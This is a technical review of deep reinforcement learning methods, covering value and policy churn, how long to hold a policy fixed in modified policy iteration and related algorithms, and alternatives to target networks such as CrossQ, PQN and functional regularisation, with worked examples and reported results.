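An agent with separate value and policy networks has churn in both. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's output on inputs outside the training batch. For a small step on one pair (s, a), the change in the value of another pair is approximately

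α δ ∇Q_θ(s, a) · ∇Q_θ(s̄, ā),

where (s̄, ā) is the other pair. A table has no churn because these gradients are perpendicular. In Baird's problem, the gradients at an upper state and at the seventh state have a product of 2. With α = 0.01, an update at an upper state with a TD error of 8.88 therefore also raises the seventh state's value by about 0.18.

Value churn changes the direction of the policy network's updates, because that network follows the slope of the value function. The resulting policy changes include policy churn, which alters the next actions in the labels and therefore the value updates. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect. They show how each kind of churn biases the next update, but leave the question of whether these biases grow to future work.

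CHAIN reduces churn by drawing a second batch at each training step and penalising differences between the outputs of a network and its previous version on that batch. The penalty can apply to the value network, the policy network or both, so the two links of the cycle can be tested separately. In TD3 and soft actor-critic, both penalties reduced the churn they targeted. Reducing policy churn often improved returns, most clearly on Ant, while reducing value churn helped only slightly. Using both penalties with the same settings did not easily combine their gains.

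Tang and Berseth suggest that reducing value churn helps little because the target network already limits its effect. They also observe that churn levels off as updates accumulate, and attribute this to the target network too. Both explanations are hypotheses, since Tang and Berseth did not compare agents with and without target networks. An equally good explanation for the first result is that the policy network controls the agent's behaviour directly.

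Tang and Berseth also varied the refresh rate of the target networks. Refreshing five times more slowly lowered TD3's final return on Walker2d from 4,059 to 3,170 but raised it on Ant from 3,069 to 3,375. For Double DQN, refreshing five times faster improved the score on both games they tested. They conclude that slower learning or refreshing does not solve the problem of churn. But they report only returns for this test, so we can't tell how much churn remained at each rate.

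Another of their experiments reverses the fixed-policy design by freezing the values while the policy learns. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns offline from a fixed dataset, and its value updates never use the policy network. IQL normally trains the value and policy networks at the same time. Tang and Berseth instead trained the value networks for a million steps, froze them, and then trained the policy for a million steps.

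IQL's policy did worse on five of six maze tasks when it learned from fully trained values, and the average score fell from about 57 to 41. Because IQL's values do not depend on its policy, the order of training should not change what the value networks learn. The drop is evidence against the idea that a policy always does better when the values are trained first. But the scores for ordinary IQL came from a published benchmark, not from runs alongside the modified version, so differences between the two sets of runs may explain some of the gap.

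### Scoring a policy update by the labels it moves

A method can also limit how much each policy update changes the labels, instead of freezing the policy. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) does this with a method called RAPO. RAPO builds mainly on TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3 that pulls the policy towards the actions in the dataset. A larger coefficient c weakens this pull.

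In TD3+BC, a single policy acts in the environment and, through a delayed copy, picks the next actions in the labels. RAPO gives these jobs to two policy networks, an execution policy and a bootstrap policy, each with its own coefficient. Every 20 steps it adjusts the bootstrap policy's coefficient c_B as follows:

1. It takes a trial gradient step on the bootstrap policy, using the current c_B.
2. On a fresh batch, it computes how far the trial step would move each label, with the target value networks held fixed:

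 Δy = γ[ Q_θ⁻(s', π_trial(s')) − Q_θ⁻(s', π(s')) ]

3. It changes c_B in the direction that makes the root mean square of Δy smaller, after scaling Δy by the typical size of the values.
4. It discards the trial step and updates the policy in the usual way.

Here Q_θ⁻ is the lower of the two target networks' estimates, and Δy is zero for transitions that end an episode. Both terms use the same frozen values, so Δy contains only the policy's part of the change in the label at those values. The root mean square keeps opposite changes from cancelling. If one label rises by 2 and another falls by 2, their mean change is 0 but their root mean square is 2.

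Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an approximation. It uses the current bootstrap policy without noise, whereas the real labels use a delayed copy with noise added to its actions. The trial step also uses plain gradient descent, while the real update uses Adam.

The RAPO experiments used 15 tasks from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. Nine are locomotion tasks, and the other six, called AntMaze, require a four-legged robot to find its way through a maze. The table shows average normalised scores over four runs per task.

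| Agent | Locomotion | AntMaze | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 80.8 | 31.7 | 61.2 |
| Two policies, c_B fixed at 5 | 89.3 | 55.8 | 75.9 |
| Two policies, both coefficients fixed at RAPO's final averages | 88.7 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| RAPO | 91.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 |

RAPO beats TD3+BC by 21.8 points. A version that fixes c_B at 5 but is otherwise the same, with two policies and an adaptive coefficient for the execution policy, beats TD3+BC by 14.7. Adapting c_B adds the remaining 7.1 points, mostly in the two largest mazes, where the scores rose from 20 to 48 and from 13 to 51.

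Fixing both coefficients at the averages RAPO ended with recovers only part of the gain, so how c_B changes during training seems to matter as well as its final value. On locomotion, the difference between this version and full RAPO comes almost entirely from one task. The starting value also matters, since adapting c_B from 1 gives 69.9 overall, worse than leaving it fixed at 5.

Cho and colleagues chose the learning rate of the coefficients separately for each task, using the same four runs whose scores they report. This favours RAPO, including over the version with a fixed c_B, which reused RAPO's choices. With a learning rate of 0.0003 for every task, RAPO's domain averages are 87.4 and 64.2, or about 78 overall, which is still well above TD3+BC.

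The ablation shows that adapting c_B with this score raises returns, but not that steadier labels are the reason, because Cho and colleagues do not report how far the labels moved in training. Unexpectedly, although the score penalises label movement, it weakened the pull towards the data, with c_B rising from 5 to final values between about 6 and 18 across all 15 tasks. This may be because the pull itself moves the policy, so a weaker pull can make each trial step smaller.

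## How long should a policy be held before it is changed?

Changing a policy too early means relying on poor value estimates, but waiting too long wastes effort evaluating a policy the agent is about to drop. Modified policy iteration, which Puterman and Shin introduced in 1978, controls this timing with M, the number of Bellman backups each greedy policy receives before the method picks a new one. Setting M = 1 gives value iteration, and the method approaches policy iteration as M goes to infinity.

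### Equal backups, different phases

*Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) uses a two-state problem that can be worked by hand. State 1 gives a reward of 0 and state 2 gives a reward of 1, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go to state 2 and stay there. Its value is 9 from state 1 and 10 from state 2.

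Suppose the estimates start at 1 for state 1 and 0 for state 2. The greedy policy then stays in state 1 and leaves state 2, which is the worst possible policy. After M backups the estimates are 0.9^M and 1 + 0.9^M, so state 2 has the higher estimate and the next greedy policy is optimal. Every later backup shrinks the largest error by 10%. The table gives the largest error after 20 backups in total, for these starting estimates and for a set that badly overestimates state 1.

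| Backups per policy, M | Estimates start at 1 and 0 | Estimates start at 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 10.94 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 10.30 |
| 10 | 3.02 | 9.02 |
| 20 | 8.88 | 3.16 |

In the first column, long phases waste backups on evaluating the worst policy. When no estimate starts above its optimal value, value iteration always does at least as well per backup as holding a policy fixed. At every state, its maximizing operator gives a value at least as high as any single policy's operator does, and it never raises such estimates above the optimum.

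In the second column, long phases help because the initial estimate of 100 is far too high. Taking a maximum keeps selecting the highest estimates, while holding the policy fixed lowers the estimates towards that policy's true values, which are 0 and 1 here. With an even longer phase, the estimates would fall well below the optimal values.

Counting backups also leaves out the main saving, which is that evaluating a held policy takes one calculation per state, while choosing a greedy action takes one for every action. If each state had 20 actions (extra copies of the original two), a phase of ten backups would take 29 calculations per state, against 200 for ten rounds of value iteration. From the first start, 400 calculations per state leave an error of 1.09 with M = 1 and less than 0.0001 with M = 10. DQN saves little this way, because one pass through its network gives the values of all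 actions. The saving is larger with continuous actions, where the agent has to train a separate policy network to find good ones.

### Why the error bound ignores M

With function approximation, each phase makes two errors. The evaluation error ε is the gap between the fitted values and M exact backups of the previous values. The greedy error ε' measures how far the new policy falls short of the greedy one. Scherrer and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the policy's values are at most

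(2γε + ε')/(1 − γ)²

below optimal, where ε and ε' are the largest errors of any phase. Without the greedy error, this is the classical bound for approximate policy iteration, and it is the same for every M.

Their proof splits the loss into the amount by which the estimate, before fitting, falls short of the optimal values and the amount by which it overstates the true value of the current policy. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and no greedy error, their inequalities give a worst-case total of 180 for any M. Overstatement accounts for 171 of this at M = 1 and 10 at M = 10. The risk with short phases is therefore an inflated estimate, which shifts in longer phases to a poor policy whose value is estimated accurately.

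In practice ε itself depends on M, because longer evaluations need more data. Scherrer and colleagues work out this trade-off for a version that trains a classifier to choose actions. It scores each action by following the current policy for M + 1 steps and adding the estimated value of the state it reaches. The value function's error therefore counts only γ^M times as much, but longer trajectories leave fewer training examples for the classifier. With a budget of B transitions for each of the two tasks and one trajectory per action, the part of the bound that depends on M is, up to constants,

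γ^M (d + √(M/B)) + √(AM/B),

where d is the value function's approximation error and A is the number of actions. For γ = 0.9, A = 4 and B = 100,000, this is smallest at M ≈ 52 when d = 1 and at M ≈ 29 when d = 0.1. Worse value functions call for longer phases.

Winnicki and Srikant study a related method with a table of values, which collects a single trajectory of M steps from each policy. They prove convergence to the optimal values if the policy improvement looks H steps ahead and

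γ^(H−1) (1 + 2(1 + γ^M)/(1 − γ)) < 1.

At γ = 0.9, this requires H = 36 when M = 1 and H = 30 when M is very large. The condition is only sufficient, but it shows that deep lookahead can make up for very short evaluations.

Evaluation errors also matter less the earlier they occur. Scherrer and colleagues show that the influence of earlier phases on the final loss shrinks exponentially. *Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton–Jacobi equations* (2026) finds the same pattern in control theory, where it trains neural networks to solve the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. Its bound multiplies an error made j policy stages ago by ρ^j, for any ρ between 0 and 1, though a smaller ρ makes the constant in front much larger. Both results suggest using short phases early in training and longer ones later, just as the refresh period K should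 grow.

### Two counters

The refresh period K determines how accurately the learner carries out one backup, and M determines how many backups one policy receives. A learner that uses both runs a nested loop:

1. Choose a policy π that is greedy with respect to the current values, and hold it.
2. Repeat M times:
 - Freeze the target network and compute labels r + γQ_θ⁻(s', π(s')).
 - Take K gradient steps on the online network.
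 - Copy θ into θ⁻.
3. Return to step 1.

The policy therefore changes every M × K gradient steps. Familiar methods correspond to particular settings:

| M | K | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Q-learning |
| 1 | Thousands | DQN |
| 1 | Until the fit is complete | Fitted Q-iteration |
| Many | 1 | TD evaluation of a held policy |
| Many | Until the fit is complete | Policy iteration with fitted evaluation |

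Settings of M and K with the same product can leave very different evaluation errors. In the one-weight problem with ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a phase of 100 gradient steps leaves 90% of the error when M = 1 and K = 100, but only 37% when M = 100 and K = 1. An agent with a larger K therefore needs a longer phase to evaluate each policy equally well. When plain TD learning diverges, however, a larger K may be necessary, and no choice of M can make up for a K that is too small.

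TD3's delayed policy updates create a very short fixed-policy phase, with two value updates per policy update. The algorithms below hold policies for much longer, and they measure the phase in environment steps because the held policy also collects the data.

### Choosing the length from a regret bound

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) introduced POLITEX, which follows one policy for ℓ steps, estimates its action values from the data, and then updates the policy. The new policy is a softmax over the sum of all value estimates so far, not only the latest. The setting has no discounting, and the agent minimises its average cost per step. Its regret is the extra cost it incurs over N steps compared with a fixed reference policy.

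The phase length enters the regret in two ways. After ℓ steps, the estimation error is assumed to be about ε₀ + √(d/ℓ), where ε₀ is the error that the features cannot remove and d is the number of features. This error costs the agent something at every step. The softmax also needs many updates to find good actions, and over N/ℓ updates this costs about √(N/ℓ) phases, or √(Nℓ) steps. Ignoring constants and d, the regret beyond ε₀N is

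N/√ℓ + √(Nℓ).

Over a million steps, the two regret terms are 100,000 and 10,000 with phases of 100 steps, 10,000 and 100,000 with phases of 10,000 steps, and about 32,000 each with phases of 1,000 steps. The best phase length is around √N for N total steps, and the regret then grows as N^(3/4). If the agent could compute the values exactly, the first term would vanish and the best phase would be a single step, so the policy is held only because estimation needs data.

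Later work reaches very different lengths:

- *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) addresses the problem that held policies may try too few alternatives to estimate their values. It splits each phase into short segments, and each segment begins with a separate exploration policy before the held policy takes over. The guarantee then requires only the exploration policy to cover the features well, not every policy that the algorithm produces.
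- *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) derives a length for general approximate policy iteration without discounting.
- *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) reduces POLITEX's regret from N^(3/4) to √N. It uses the fact that the policies change slowly, and it requires the estimation error to fall as 1/√k after k phases.

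| Analysis | Phase length, ignoring constants | For N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | √N | 1,000 |
| *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* | N^(3/5) | 4,000 |
| *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* | log N | 14 |

These lengths differ by a factor of about 700 because the analyses make different assumptions about how the estimation error shrinks. They are also upper bounds, so they are of little use for choosing the best length for a real agent. The shortest one suggests that a phase can be brief if the agent pools data across phases instead of starting each evaluation from scratch.

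POLITEX was competitive with some alternatives in experiments on a queueing problem, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe their results on the Atari game Ms Pacman as preliminary. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) applied the same pattern to problems where the agent cannot observe the full state. Each round evaluates one policy by TD learning and then updates it with exponential weights, and the regret bound includes the TD error.

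Holding the policy fixed does not obviously save data overall. Dong and Tong (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dependent Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate each policy on data from a fixed behaviour policy and use this evaluation within policy iteration. Their method needs about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) samples to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. They note that this matches known bounds for Q-learning, which constantly changes the policy it evaluates.

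### Holding policies so that other agents can learn

When several agents learn at once, each one's environment includes the others, so the rewards and transitions it faces change whenever another agent changes its policy. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) makes the environment stationary during "exploration phases" by having all agents hold their policies fixed. Each agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own costs, and need not know that the others exist.

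During a phase, each agent follows its held policy, occasionally takes a random action, and runs Q-learning on its own experience. Only the behaviour policies are fixed. Q-learning still evaluates the greedy policy, so each agent learns its best reply to the others' current behaviour. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is already a near-best reply keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps its old policy with some probability, called inertia, or switches to a near-best reply.

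Inertia prevents agents from switching past each other. Suppose two agents are rewarded only for choosing the same side, and one is on the left and the other on the right. If both switch to their best reply, they miss each other again, and can keep doing so forever. If each stays put with probability one half, then half the time exactly one of them switches and they end up on the same side.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that holding policies fixed in phases lets agents learn an equilibrium in games where, from any joint policy, some sequence of single-agent best replies leads to one. These games include all problems in which the agents share one cost function. For any probability below 1, if the phases are long enough, the agents will be at an equilibrium with at least that probability after enough phases. If the phase lengths grow fast enough, the policies converge with probability one. The proof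 doesn't specify how long the phases must be.

One study measured the effect of phase length in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The state indicates to the agents, with 70% reliability, whether both cooperated in the previous round. Two of the 16 possible joint policies are equilibria. For each phase length, the study ran 1,000 policy updates starting from each of the 16 joint policies.

| Steps per phase | Share of policy updates at an equilibrium |
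|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8% |
| 25 | 52.7% |
| 50 | 78.4% |
| 100 | 92.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% |

Lengthening phases beyond 1,000 steps brings little further gain. But the comparison gives every length the same number of policy updates, so the agents take 10,000 steps in total with the shortest phases and 50 million with the longest. The table therefore shows how long a phase must be for reliable updates, but not which length lets the agents learn fastest. An equilibrium is also not necessarily a good outcome, since both agents always defect in one of the two equilibria.

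*Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games* (2023) extends the method to continuous states and tests phases of 100 to 100,000 steps. It also compares phase lengths at the same phase number, over the first ten phases, so runs with longer phases again use more data.

### Holding a policy to measure it

TD7, a successor to TD3, holds its policy for another reason, which is to measure that policy's performance over complete episodes. Most off-policy agents train after every environment step, so the policy changes during an episode and the episode's return doesn't measure any single policy. This matters because performance fluctuates a lot. *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang et al., 2023) found that in the last million steps of TD3's training, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten evaluations would be 50% worse than the current one.

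TD7 assesses each policy by holding it fixed, without training, for one episode during the first 750,000 steps and for up to 20 episodes after that. It then takes as many gradient steps as it collected transitions. If the policy's worst episode beats the current checkpoint's worst episode, TD7 saves the policy as the new checkpoint, which it uses at test time. An assessment stops as soon as one episode falls below the checkpoint's score, which limits the time spent on poor policies.

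Fujimoto and colleagues also tried assessments of up to 10, 20 or 50 episodes from the start of training. The table gives the average return on five simulated robot tasks, relative to standard TD7.

| Maximum episodes per policy | After 300,000 steps | After 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 89% | 99% |
| 50 | 57% | 95% |

All these agents take one gradient step per environment step on average, so the early losses do not come from less training. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute them to exploring with a stale policy, which makes the data less diverse and delays feedback on each update. On HalfCheetah, the return after 300,000 steps fell from 15,031 to 6,658 with assessments of up to 50 episodes. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so only six policies would collect data in that time if no assessment stopped early.

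Short early phases and longer later ones fit the theory, but holding the policy fixed did not itself make TD7 learn better. The clearest evidence comes from comparing two agents after a million steps. One holds its policy fixed during assessments and the other trains after every step, but both use their current policy at test time.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
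| Trains after every step | 17,123 | 3,361 | 5,718 | 8,605 | 7,381 |
| Holds its policy, tests the current one | 17,420 | 2,940 | 5,765 | 8,748 | 7,162 |
| Holds its policy, tests the checkpoint | 17,434 | 3,512 | 6,097 | 8,509 | 7,429 |

The first two rows are about equal, with differences in both directions. The checkpoint adds a little on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, so the small benefit comes from selecting a good policy for testing. But most of these runs used one-episode phases, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer ones.

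### The jump at the end of a phase

Long phases also make each policy change more consequential. In the two-state problem, suppose one learner's estimates are 0.01 for state 1 and 0 for state 2, and another's are the reverse. The first holds the worst policy and the second holds the best. Their estimates are identical after one backup but differ by 5.5 in both states after ten. Scherrer and colleagues use this example to prove that, for M above 1, a phase is not a contraction under any measure of distance. Both learners still reach the optimal policy, since the first switches to it in the next phase. But when estimates are noisy, a tiny error at the switch can determine which policy the agent evaluates for the whole phase.

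The algorithms above make the policy change less abruptly between phases, in different ways. In POLITEX, each new estimate adds only a little to the sum in the softmax. With two actions and 1,000 phases, its theoretical settings allow one phase to raise an action's probability from 50% to at most 51.9%. In the multi-agent method, inertia makes it less likely that all agents change policy at once.

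After a full assessment of 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each, TD7 takes 20,000 gradient steps and refreshes its target networks 80 times before the new policy first acts. The checkpoint protects the agent's test score if the new policy performs badly, but the new policy still collects the next batch of data.

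## Can value learning be stable without a target network?

A target network slows learning, because new value estimates don't affect the labels until the next refresh, and it takes up memory. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns the word game Wordle with 264 million parameters, 88 million of them in the target network. Removing the target network saves less than a third of the memory used in training, because the Adam optimizer also stores two running averages for every parameter it updates.

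*Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) reports that plain Q-learning did well on small control problems, and that adding a target network refreshed every 4, 64 or 256 updates made it worse. On 15 Atari games, however, DQN's area under the learning curve fell by 60% when Vincent and colleagues removed the target network. When both versions also used layer normalisation, it fell by only 10%. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, separately for each input, so that they have a mean of 0 and a fixed spread.

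### Normalising the features

Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) removed the target networks from DDPG on four simulated robot tasks, and the agent learned none of them. With layer normalisation it trained stably, but on average it still did worse than DDPG with target networks. Their method, CrossNorm, beat standard DDPG on all four tasks without target networks. It normalises each feature using its average over both the stored pairs (s, a) and the next pairs (s', a') that appear in the labels. On a fixed set of a million transitions, subtracting this average was enough to keep the value estimates from diverging.

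Baird's problem shows how the subtraction can help. As before, u is the value of each upper state and v that of the seventh, to which every transition leads. Suppose we subtract from every feature vector an equal mixture of the average current features and the average next features. The same mixture of the values must then be zero:

½ (6u + v)/7 + ½ v = 0, or 3u + 4v = 0.

So v always has the opposite sign to u, and the label γv pulls u toward zero. With α = 0.01, the values halve about every 53 sweeps, whereas without the subtraction they double about every 290. The subtraction also prevents this linear function from giving all seven states the same non-zero value, but a deep network can add a constant back in a later layer.

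*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to soft actor-critic using batch normalisation, which normalises each feature across a batch of inputs. Batch normalisation works badly with a target network because the target network uses averages copied from the online network, which computed them on stored actions, but has to evaluate actions from the current policy, which have different averages. CrossQ drops the target network and passes both groups of inputs through the online network as one batch, so a single set of averages covers both.

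CrossQ takes one gradient step per environment step. On six robot tasks it matched or beat REDQ and DroQ, which each take 20, except early in training on Ant. Training on Humanoid took 35 minutes, compared with about 138 for each of the other two. Part of CrossQ's advantage comes from value networks eight times as wide as those in ordinary soft actor-critic.

Bhatt and colleagues also separated the effect of the target network from that of batch normalisation. Soft actor-critic with its usual activation function, which has no upper limit, diverges without a target network. They therefore switched to tanh, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. With tanh, the agent does not diverge when it loses its target network, so they could compare agents with and without one:

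- Removing the target network alone improved learning only slightly.
- Adding batch normalisation while keeping the target network gave an agent that learned nothing in half of the environments.
- Removing the target network and adding batch normalisation gave the best results by a clear margin.

Most of the speed-up therefore comes from batch normalisation, and removing the target network helps mainly by making batch normalisation usable. Other bounded activation functions also prevented divergence, which suggests that feature size matters.

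### Why bounded features help

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, give a theoretical reason. They look for conditions under which the average TD update moves the parameters towards the solution from wherever they are. Off-policy data and nonlinearity each contribute a term that can violate this. For a direction z in parameter space, the off-policy term is

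γ E[ g(x') g(x) ] − E[ g(x)² ], with g(x) = z · ∇Q_θ(x).

Here x is a state–action pair in the data, x' is the next pair, and g(x) is the rate at which the value of x changes as the parameters move along z. Learning is stable if the sum of this term and the nonlinear term is negative for every z.

For a given g(x'), the off-policy term is largest when g(x) = γg(x')/2, where it equals γ²g(x')²/4, so it can be large only if g(x') is large. In the one-weight problem at ρ = 1.8, learning diverges because the next state's feature is twice the current one. Layer normalisation, in the form Gallici and colleagues analyse, limits the length of every feature vector to 1. For the last layer's weights, g(x') then cannot exceed the length of z if the activation function after the normalisation has a slope of at most 1. For a z of length 1, the off-policy term is therefore at most γ²/4, whichever policies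 choose the actions. The earlier layers and the nonlinear term add amounts that shrink towards zero as the network gets wider.

A penalty that pulls the last layer's weights towards zero can cancel the remaining γ²/4. Gallici and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, TD learning converges without a target network, even on off-policy data, if the network is wide enough and the other weights have a much weaker penalty.

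The required penalty can badly distort the values. At γ = 0.99, its strength must exceed 0.245. If a state leads back to itself with a reward of 1 and has a single feature equal to 1, its true value is 100, but the penalised solution is 1/(0.01 + 0.245), or about 3.9. The ridge penalty of Zhang and colleagues introduces the same kind of bias.

In practice, Gallici and colleagues needed the penalty only on Baird's problem, and even there layer normalisation provided most of the stability. They used layer normalisation alone in all their other experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover the agent they ran. But the bound still explains why normalisation makes divergence less likely.

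### Q-learning in many environments at once

That agent, PQN, is Q-learning without a target network or a large replay buffer. It runs many copies of the environment in parallel and trains on the transitions they have just produced, so its data are close to what its current policy would generate. It is still off-policy, because it explores at random while its labels assume greedy actions. Its λ-returns rely less on bootstrapping than one-step targets do. With γ = 0.99, on-policy data and long trajectories, a complete backup with λ = 0.65 multiplies the error by 0.972, compared with 0.99 for a one-step target.

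On ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in one hour instead of 2.5. It also beat Double DQN on the same number of frames with 780,000 gradient steps instead of 12.5 million. On all 57 games, it matched Rainbow's median score after 100 million extra frames, in about a fiftieth of the training time. It reached human-level scores on 40 games and did worst on games that are hard to explore. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, PQN with a recurrent network scored 16% and PPO 15.3% after a billion steps. Storing a million of this game's observations would take about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, so removing the replay buffer saves far more memory there than removing the target network.

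These comparisons change too many things at once to show what the missing target network costs or gains. The ablations say more about which conditions matter:

| Change to PQN | Effect |
|---|---|
| No layer normalisation | Clearly worse on the ten Atari games |
| Batch normalisation throughout the network | Can be worse than no normalisation |
| One-step targets instead of λ = 0.65 | Clearly worse |
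| Few parallel environments | Still learns, but less well |
| Replay buffer of a million transitions | Same final performance, about six times the training time |

The result in the last row is unexpected because a large buffer makes the data more off-policy. So PQN did not need fresh data to stay stable in this test. Parallel environments still matter for speed, but a robot or other physical system usually has only one.

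### Separating the two jobs of a target network

A target network supplies the labels, and it also keeps the online network from moving too far from its past self. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, show this by rewriting the update. The error that DQN-style learning reduces is

r + γQ_θ⁻(s', a') − Q_θ(s, a) = [ r + γQ_θ(s', a') − Q_θ(s, a) ] − γ[ Q_θ(s', a') − Q_θ⁻(s', a') ].

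The first bracket is the ordinary TD error with a live label. The second measures how far the next state's value has moved since the last refresh, and it damps the update. The task fixes its strength at γ, so a designer can change its effect only through the refresh period. It measures the movement at s' but corrects the prediction at s. If the features of the two states point in opposite directions, the correction pushes the parameters further from the frozen copy. This is why the one-weight problem diverges at ρ = −1.5 with a long refresh period, even though TD learning converges there.

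Functional regularisation, their alternative, keeps the live label and measures the movement at s:

r + γQ_θ(s', a') − Q_θ(s, a) − κ[ Q_θ(s, a) − Q_θ⁻(s, a) ].

The coefficient κ sets the strength of the brake separately from the discount. In the one-weight problem, if κ + 1 − ρ is positive, a complete fit now multiplies the error by κ/(κ + 1 − ρ) at each refresh. If κ + 1 − ρ is negative, w diverges within the cycle.

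| ρ | Target network | Functional regularisation, κ = 1 | Functional regularisation, κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | −1.50 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 1.8 | 1.80 | 5.00 | Diverges within the cycle |

At ρ = 0.9, a weak brake lets live values move further in each cycle, so learning is faster per refresh. At ρ = 1.8, the multiplier stays above 1 however large κ is. For linear functions with independent features, the same formula applies to each eigenvalue of the matrix R, so functional regularisation with complete fits converges whenever fitted evaluation does, if κ is large enough for each fit to settle. This includes the example of Wu and colleagues in which TD learning spirals outwards.

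Piché and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four rooms, where all true values lie between 0 and 1. When the agent acted randomly half the time, a target network with a refresh period of 10 gave a median error slightly above 1, a sign of mild divergence. A period of 100 worked best, and longer periods made learning too slow. Tuning κ and the period together gave better results than tuning the period alone, and the advantage grew as the agent acted more randomly.

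On six Atari games, they replaced the target-network loss in three agents and kept the refresh period. DQN improved on all six, for example from 7,321 to 10,118 on Qbert. Double DQN improved on four but fell from 10,638 to 7,124 on Seaquest. Rainbow improved clearly on two, roughly matched its old score on three and did worse on Breakout. They tuned κ for DQN and Double DQN on two seeds separate from the ten they report, but left the original agents at their default settings, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

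Functional regularisation removes the delay in the labels but still needs a second copy of the network. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) uses the frozen copy in a similar way. Its agent, MEME, computes labels from the online network, and ignores a training example if the online prediction is already far from the frozen one, relative to the typical TD error, and the update would push it further away. MEME exceeded the human baseline on all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, while its predecessor Agent57 needed 78 billion. MEME also changed other parts of Agent57, including the network and the return estimates, so using labels from the online network explains only part of the gain.

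Limiting how fast the online network changes can also help when a frozen target network supplies the labels. Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network*, kept the target network in DQN and Rainbow and added a term that pulls the online network toward it. Both agents improved markedly on Atari. This is evidence that the usual limits on the online network's changes are often too weak, whichever network supplies the labels.

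### Freezing only the last layer

Iterated shared Q-learning (Vincent and colleagues) saves most of the memory a target network needs by keeping a frozen copy of only the last linear layer, called the head. To compute a label, the agent passes s' through the current online network and applies the frozen head to the resulting features. If the features were fixed, this would be the same as an ordinary target network, because only the head would be learned. In a deep network the features keep changing, so the labels still drift between refreshes, but less than they would with nothing frozen.

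The agent can add more heads at little cost. With J learned heads and one frozen head, the procedure is:

1. Train head 1 on labels from the frozen head, head 2 on labels from head 1, and so on up to head J.
2. To act, pick one of the learned heads at random and usually take its highest-valued action.
3. Every K gradient steps, copy each head into the one before it, so that head 1 becomes the frozen head.

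If every fit were complete, head J would be J backups ahead of the frozen head. But each refresh moves the whole chain forward by only one backup, as in DQN, so the extra heads provide a fixed lead, not a faster rate of backups. They also give each backup up to J cycles of training, which may matter more when the fits are incomplete.

The table gives the area under the learning curve as a percentage of what the same agent achieved with a full target network.

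| Task | No target network | Iterated shared Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Atari games, standard network, no normalisation | 40% | 82% with J = 1, 85% with J = 3 |
| 15 Atari games, standard network, layer normalisation | 90% | 106% with J = 9 |
| 10 Atari games, larger network, layer normalisation | 92% | About 100% with many heads |
| 10 Atari games, learning offline from 10% of a DQN agent's data | 74% | 94% with J = 9 |
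| Wordle, learning offline | Slightly below 100% | Over 105% with J = 9 |

A single frozen head recovers most of the lost performance in the first row, where the network has no other protection against divergence. On seven hard simulated-robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, one frozen head recovered the performance lost by removing the target network, and nine learned heads did no better than one. The agent there had 49% fewer parameters than the version with a target network. Training time stayed about the same, except on Wordle.

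Vincent and colleagues measured how much one gradient step changes the labels. The change was smaller with a frozen head than with no target network, and it is zero by definition with a full target network. The labels changed more with nine learned heads than with one, but the results were usually better, so steadier labels can't be the whole explanation. The extra heads also produced features with a higher effective rank, meaning that the network used more independent features, and Vincent and colleagues suggest that this helps too.

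### Taking the lower of two estimates

Hendawy, Metternich and colleagues (2025), in *Use the Online Network If You Can*, keep the full target network and try to reduce only the delay. Their method, MINTO, takes the lower of the online and frozen estimates for each next action and then the maximum over actions:

r + γ max over a' of min( Q_θ⁻(s', a'), Q_θ(s', a') ).

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the frozen network valued two next actions at 1.0 and 0.8, and the online network valued them at 1.1 and 1.5, so the DQN label was 0.90 and the live label was 1.35. The MINTO label is also 0.90, but it would drop to 0.63 if the online values had fallen to 0.6 and 0.7 instead. MINTO labels therefore reflect falling estimates immediately but rising ones only after the next refresh.

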